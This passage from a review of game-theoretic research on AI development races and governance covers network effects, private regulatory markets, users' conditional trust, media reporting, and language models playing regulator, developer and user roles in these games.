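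Deals become less useful as competition weakens. In the example, each firm kept 50% of the benefit when both chose the same technology. If arranging a deal costs 0.1, firms that propose deals prevail as long as this share is below 65.8%. The limit falls to 58.3% at a cost of 1 and 50% at a cost of 2. Above the limit, deals bring little or no improvement and can lower the average payoff. In groups of five, deals helped when the market had room for two high-technology firms, but not when all five could adopt the high technology without competing.

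*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* models the same problem with an outside body that has a limited budget. The body can pay firms to join an agreement, and it can either reward those that keep it or punish those that break it. When the body spent its whole budget on compliance, rewards produced more coordination than punishment at every budget size.

When some of the money was spent on participation, the result depended on the value of the high technology. When the technology brought a profit of 2, rewards did up to 31 percentage points better, although punishment led by 11 points at one combination of budget and allocation. When the profit was 5, punishment usually did slightly better, by at most 7.5 points. The paper's summary that rewards consistently work better is therefore too strong. Its results also qualify Han's earlier finding that ensuring participation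 matters as much as compliance. When the technology was more valuable and compliance was rewarded, every shift of money towards participation reduced coordination.

Developers in the race models cannot pay each other in this way, and the winner keeps the whole prize. In their paper on pledges, Han and colleagues discuss the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies commit in advance to share extreme profits with society. They do not model it, but note that it would need substantial legal infrastructure.

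### Races in unequal networks

In the race models described so far, every developer can compete with and copy every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, placed developers on networks, some always safe and others always unsafe. Each developer races separately against each neighbour, adds up its payoffs and can copy only its neighbours.

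Almost nothing changed on a square lattice of 1,024 developers with four neighbours each. The researchers then used scale-free networks of 1,000 developers, who also averaged four links each. In these networks, most developers have few links and a few hubs have very many. In short races, unsafe development fell in much of the dilemma zone. It fell most in clustered networks, where a developer's neighbours are often linked to each other.

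A hub with 50 links runs 50 races, so its total payoff usually far exceeds its neighbours', and they tend to copy it. In the earlier example with a setback probability of 65%, an unsafe hub earns about 53 per link while its neighbours are safe, but only 27 once they have copied it. A safe hub whose neighbours copy it earns 51 per link. Over 50 links, that is about 2,550 for the safe hub and 1,350 for the unsafe one, so safety spreads when hubs influence each other.

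By the same arithmetic, an unsafe hub among unsafe neighbours earns 46 per link at a setback probability of 40%, not far below the safe hub's 51, which may be why networks help less at low risk. In the preprint's simulations, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) found that hubs led the shift to safety at setback probabilities of 65% and 78%. The network did not improve the outcome in the low-risk part of the dilemma zone, where they conclude that regulation would still be necessary.

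The benefit depends on hubs earning more in total. When the researchers divided each developer's payoff by its number of links, as if links were costly to maintain, the results were almost the same as on a lattice. In long races, hubs favoured unsafe development. This helped where taking risks raised developers' welfare, but sometimes increased unsafe development where safety was better.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also made developers permanently safe one after another, starting with the most connected, up to 10% of the population. In a short race with a setback probability of 50%, converting the most connected developers sharply reduced unsafe development, and converting less connected ones added little. At a setback probability of 10%, in the innovation zone, unsafe development declined more gradually. In a population without a network, making 10% of developers permanently safe had hardly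 any effect on the rest.

In long races, a single developer who always developed safely (0.1% of the population) was usually enough to make everyone else do the same, if that developer occupied the network's largest hub. This happened even where unsafe development would have given developers higher payoffs, so a single intervention could cause over-regulation throughout the network.

Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators could concentrate on a few influential developers, and that greater diversity of connections would reduce the need for regulation. Both conclusions depend on smaller developers copying the safety practices of larger ones. The second also requires that an unsafe developer with many connections loses income when the developers it is connected to become unsafe too. A company would not have this reason to be safe if it were so far ahead that its smaller rivals' choices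 hardly affected its income.

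## Regulators, auditors, users and media as players

In Han's earlier models, the outside body that punishes broken pledges has no expenses and always does its job. Real enforcement costs money, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether an agency is spending it. From 2023, Han and his coauthors built models in which the enforcers also respond to incentives, and later added the people who use AI and the journalists who report on it.

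### Paying private regulators

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies regulatory markets, which Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019. In such a market, the government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and every AI developer must submit to one of them. Competition is supposed to push the regulators to find better ways of testing new systems. The 2024 journal version by Bova and colleagues calls the private regulators auditors.

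Each regulator in the model is either careful or lax. A careful regulator loses 1 unit before any government payment and catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time, while a lax one breaks even and catches nobody. Developers know which kind they face before they choose how to behave. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are opportunists, who are safe only under a careful regulator. The developers then compete in the short race of the 2020 model, except that a developer caught being unsafe must slow to half the speed of a safe one.

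The government cannot see how careful a regulator is, so a flat payment would reward both kinds equally. Bova and colleagues compare two alternatives. A bounty pays a regulator only for catching unsafe developers. A vigilant incentive pays every regulator, but the government takes the money back if the regulator missed unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2, regulators earn the following:

| Developers | Bounty, careful | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, careful | Vigilant, lax |
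|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Opportunists | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With the bounty, regulators never gain by being careful. This is partly because the bounty is only 1.2, and it would have to exceed 1.67 to cover the cost of care even if every developer were unsafe. A larger bounty would not be enough either, because opportunists behave well when their regulator is careful. The regulator then catches nobody and loses 1, however large the bounty. With a bounty of 3, regulators would become careful while developers were always unsafe, but would stop once developers had adapted.

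The vigilant incentive rewards regulators for deterrence. A regulator of opportunists keeps its payment only if it is careful, so it does better by being careful when the payment exceeds the extra cost of care, which is 1 here.

Careful regulation must also change developers' behavior. With a speed advantage of 1.5 and a setback probability of 60%, a safe developer facing an unsafe rival normally gets none of the prize. If the regulator catches the rival 60% of the time, and a caught rival still has one chance in three of winning, the safe developer wins 40% of the time, which is enough for safety to spread. In the simulations, developers' choices best matched what would raise their welfare when the detection rate was about 60%.

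Some unsafe development still remains. Under careful regulators, opportunists and always-safe developers both develop safely, so the population can drift towards always-safe developers. Lax regulators then earn 1.2 and careful ones 0.2, so regulators stop checking and unsafe developers return.

A higher payment would reduce this problem but risk over-regulation. If developers are unsafe whatever the regulator does, a careful regulator keeps its payment only when it catches both competitors, which happens 36% of the time. It therefore stops checking when the payment is 1.2, which is the better outcome in the innovation zone, but would continue if the payment were above about 2.8. Bova and colleagues see this ability to stop as an advantage over a government regulator that always checks. With the same detection rate, the government regulator eliminated unsafe development in the dilemma zone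 but also slowed developers in the innovation zone.

The comparison depends on numbers that nobody has measured. As an illustration for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, Bova and colleagues use a setback probability of around 50% and a speed advantage of around 4. These values lie mostly in the innovation zone, so a regulatory market would mainly cause over-regulation. In a version of the model that counts harm to outsiders, regulatory markets raised welfare much more when this harm was large, for example a fifth of the benefit of getting AI sooner, and higher payments became easier to justify.

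The vigilant incentive depends on the government discovering what the regulator missed, and the model assumes that it always does. If the government discovered only half of the failures, a lax regulator overseeing opportunists would keep its payment half the time, and the payment would have to exceed 2 instead of 1. Bova and colleagues accept that the government needs its own capacity to monitor developers, but it needs private regulators less as that capacity improves.

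In the model, regulators get their incentive from the government, whereas under existing proposals developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers. According to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Connecticut's 2026 AI law, for example, creates a pilot scheme with up to five independent verification organisations, whose certificates would help developers in court. Bova and colleagues expected that developers free to set the price would pay more to a regulator likely to judge them favourably, which would weaken the incentive to be careful.

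### Users who watch the regulator

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova et al., 2024), with Han as corresponding author, added users as players. In each game, one user chooses whether to adopt an AI system, one developer chooses whether to make it safe, and one regulator chooses whether to enforce the rules. In the main example, safe AI is worth 4 to the user, and adoption brings the developer and the regulator 4 each. The regulator's 4 could come from a tax on sales. Safety costs the developer 0.5 and enforcement costs the regulator 0.5. If the regulator enforces the rules against an unsafe developer, the developer loses 1.5 and the regulator pays another 0.5 to impose the penalty.

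| If the user adopts | User | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe developer, regulator enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe developer, regulator doesn't | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe developer, regulator enforces | 4ε | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe developer, regulator doesn't | 4ε | 4 | 4 |

The number ε is the value of unsafe AI relative to safe AI, and is negative if unsafe AI does more harm than good. If users don't adopt the AI, nobody earns anything, but safety and enforcement still cost 0.5 each.

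The regulator always does better by not enforcing, so developers have no reason to be safe. Raising the penalty for developers doesn't help, because the regulator doesn't impose it. Users then adopt unsafe AI if it still has some value to them, and otherwise adopt nothing.

Alalawi and colleagues first tried giving regulators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch, but this fails in a similar way. A reward above 1 makes enforcement worthwhile while developers are unsafe. Once developers become safe, regulators have nobody to catch and stop enforcing, so unsafe development returns. In one of the paper's examples, the reward exceeds the cost of imposing the penalty by 1.5. If all users adopt, the payoffs imply a cycle around a point where two thirds of developers are safe and one third of regulators enforce. Doubling the penalty for developers would halve the share of regulators who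 enforce at this point but leave the share of safe developers unchanged. Only a larger reward or cheaper enforcement would increase the share of safe developers.

Conditional trust works better. Here users can see whether the regulator enforces the rules, and they adopt AI only if it does. A regulator that stops enforcing then loses the 4 units it gets from adoption and saves only 0.5, so it keeps enforcing even when every developer is safe, which breaks the cycle. While regulators are lax, conditional users don't adopt AI, so they risk nothing. Conditional trust can therefore spread by chance, which gives regulators a reason to start enforcing.

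For this to work, the regulator must gain more from adoption than it spends on enforcement, and the penalty must exceed the developer's cost of safety. When Alalawi and colleagues raised the cost of enforcement from 0.5 to 5, the first condition failed. Safety then appeared only as part of a cycle, which required that unsafe AI have some value and that the reward for catching developers be high enough. Conditional trust could also leave users worse off. If unsafe AI is worth a fifth as much as safe AI, users who adopt unconditionally get 0.8, while those who wait for a regulator that never acts get nothing.

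The paper recommends investing in public capacity to test AI and helping users tell good regulators from bad ones. The second recommendation matters more, because users in the model know, by assumption, how much effort a regulator makes. If they saw only its approvals, a regulator funded by sales could profit from approving everything.

### Trust as reduced monitoring

Adopting a product is different from trusting its maker. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) used evolutionary game theory to study trust in repeated games, and offered its results as hypotheses for experiments to test. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), again with Han as corresponding author, defines trust as checking less often and applies this definition to users who deal with the same developer over many rounds.

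Suppose there are ten rounds, safe AI is worth 4 per round, unsafe AI does 4 units of harm, and each check costs 0.5. Two of the strategies begin by checking every round. After three rounds of the same behaviour from the developer, they check only 20% of the time. Average payoffs per round are then:

| User | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts and never checks | 4 | −4 |
| Checks every round | 3.5 | −0.9 |
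| Checks less after good behaviour | 3.78 | −0.9 |
| Checks less after bad behaviour | 3.5 | −0.62 |
| Never adopts | 0 | 0 |

Users who check on developers can make safety more profitable than unsafe development without any fine. If a sale is worth 4 per round and safety costs 0.5, a safe developer earns 3.5 per round from these users, while an unsafe one makes a single sale before they leave and averages 0.4. But when nearly all developers are safe, users who never check earn the most, and others copy them. Once users stop checking, an unsafe developer earns 4 instead of 3.5, so a fine must exceed the extra cost of safety, here 0.5, to deter it.

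With such a fine, developers stay safe even if users trust them without checking, but checking still matters for making developers safe in the first place. If nobody adopts AI, no fine applies and safety only lowers developers' payoffs. Users who never check gain from adopting only when more than half of developers are safe, while users who check every round gain once about a fifth are.

Checking every round beats blind trust if a check costs less than the share of unsafe developers times the harm that checking avoids. That harm is 3.6 per round here, so the limit is 1.8 if half of developers are unsafe and 0.36 if a tenth are. With a tenth unsafe, the limit rises to about 0.73 for users who check less after good behaviour.

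Bashir and colleagues found three long-run outcomes: nobody adopts AI and developers are unsafe, people widely use unsafe AI, or people widely use safe AI. The third requires a fine larger than the cost of safety, and checking costs low enough for users to check at least occasionally. They also modelled players who learn by trial and error instead of copying others. The cost of checking mattered in this model too, and a mix of user strategies made safe outcomes more robust.

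The fine in this model is automatic, so the model avoids the problem in the game by Alalawi and colleagues, where regulators stop enforcing. If an authority punished only a quarter of unsafe sales, the fine would have to be more than four times the cost of safety.

### Media as a soft regulator

Few users can check an AI developer themselves, but they can read news reports about it. After the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit contracts stopped former employees from criticising the company, OpenAI removed the clauses. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, including Han, 2025) examines whether reporting could keep AI development safe without a regulator.

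Users in this model can always adopt, never adopt, or follow one of two media outlets. The good outlet investigates and identifies a developer correctly with probability q, and users pay for its reports. The bad outlet is free and guesses. If all users follow the good outlet, a safe developer makes a sale with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q. Safety pays when

cost of safety < (2q − 1) × value of a sale

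If a sale is worth 4, safety can cost up to 3.2 when reports are 90% accurate, but only 0.8 when they are 60% accurate. The bad outlet gives developers no reason to be safe, because it recommends safe and unsafe products equally often.

Users must also find the reports worth buying. If a user gains 4 from a safe product and loses 6 from an unsafe one, the payoffs imply that a report is worth at most 1.92 at 90% accuracy, or 0.48 at 60%, whatever the mix of safe and unsafe developers. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found the same pattern numerically. Safe development and adoption could collapse if reports were too inaccurate or too expensive, or if safety cost too much. They supplemented the equations with finite-population simulations, each run 100 times.

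Good reporting also reduces demand for reports. Once every developer is safe, users do better by adopting AI systems without paying for reports, and unsafe developers can then return. The mechanism also doesn't help people harmed by an AI system they never chose to use.

In *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025, with Han as corresponding author), media outlets choose whether to investigate. In the main example, outlets that don't investigate are wrong half the time. If all users follow the media, an outlet benefits from investigating when the cost is less than half the reputation at stake, meaning the reputation it gains from a correct report plus what it loses from a wrong one. An investigation that costs 5 is therefore worthwhile only if more than 10 units of reputation are at stake.

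Balabanova and colleagues also compared media reporting on developers with media reporting on regulators. When outlets accurately exposed unsafe developers, developers became safe and regulators stopped enforcing, since users no longer needed regulators. When outlets reported on regulators, the result resembled conditional trust. Regulators enforced and developers were safe, except where enforcement was very expensive and unsafe AI still had some value.

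### Language models as players

Language models have also played two of these games. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), which has Han as corresponding and joint last author, used the game of Alalawi and colleagues. Three copies of the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large, played the user, developer and regulator. Each copy received the payoffs and chose without talking to the others. Some games lasted one round and others ten.

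In one-round games without conditional trust, theory usually predicted that users would adopt unsafe AI and regulators would not enforce. When GPT-4o played the roles, users mostly refused to adopt, regulators often enforced, and developers were divided. With Mistral Large, users mostly adopted, developers mostly chose safety, and regulators mostly enforced, even when enforcement was expensive.

Conditional trust moved the two models in opposite directions. GPT-4o became more trusting and more compliant whether enforcement was cheap or expensive, although theory predicts this only when it is cheap. Mistral Large switched to no adoption, no safety and no enforcement in both cases, which theory predicts only when enforcement is expensive.

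Over ten rounds, GPT-4o came closer to the theory's one-round predictions. In the roles of developer and regulator, it cooperated at first but less over time, and as a user it showed little trust throughout. Mistral Large's cooperation dipped and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that both the payoffs and attitudes learned from training data influence the models' choices, but they did not test this.

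Balabanova and colleagues ran their four-player game for one round with the same two models. As in the theory, media outlets investigated when enough reputation was at stake, and regulators did not enforce when the media watched developers. When the media watched regulators, developers were unsafe more often than the theory predicts.

Neither paper's main text reports how many times the researchers ran each game, which makes it hard to separate a model's tendencies from chance. The prompt that Balabanova and colleagues printed also labels the choices Option A and Option B without stating which action each stands for. It describes the developer as either moving quickly or being cautious, in that order, but the payoffs make Option A the cautious choice. The order is also reversed for the regulator and the user. A model that tried to act cautiously without working through the payoffs could have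 picked the unsafe option.

*Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven models in the race game and checked whether they understood the game before interpreting their moves. Models that recalled the rules well could still lose track of the state of the race or miscalculate expected payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic or changing the answer format could change their moves, even though the rules stayed the same.

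Games between language models are not evidence of how firms or officials behave. A model told to act as a regulator has no budget, superiors or career, and GPT-4o and Mistral Large made very different choices when given the same payoffs. Both models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones. The games are more relevant to how AI agents might act if people gave them a role in governance, and Buscemi and colleagues warn against automating that work. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) still list simulations with language models among the methods for studying how AI development and regulation shape each other. They also caution that a machine can behave like a person without reasoning like one.
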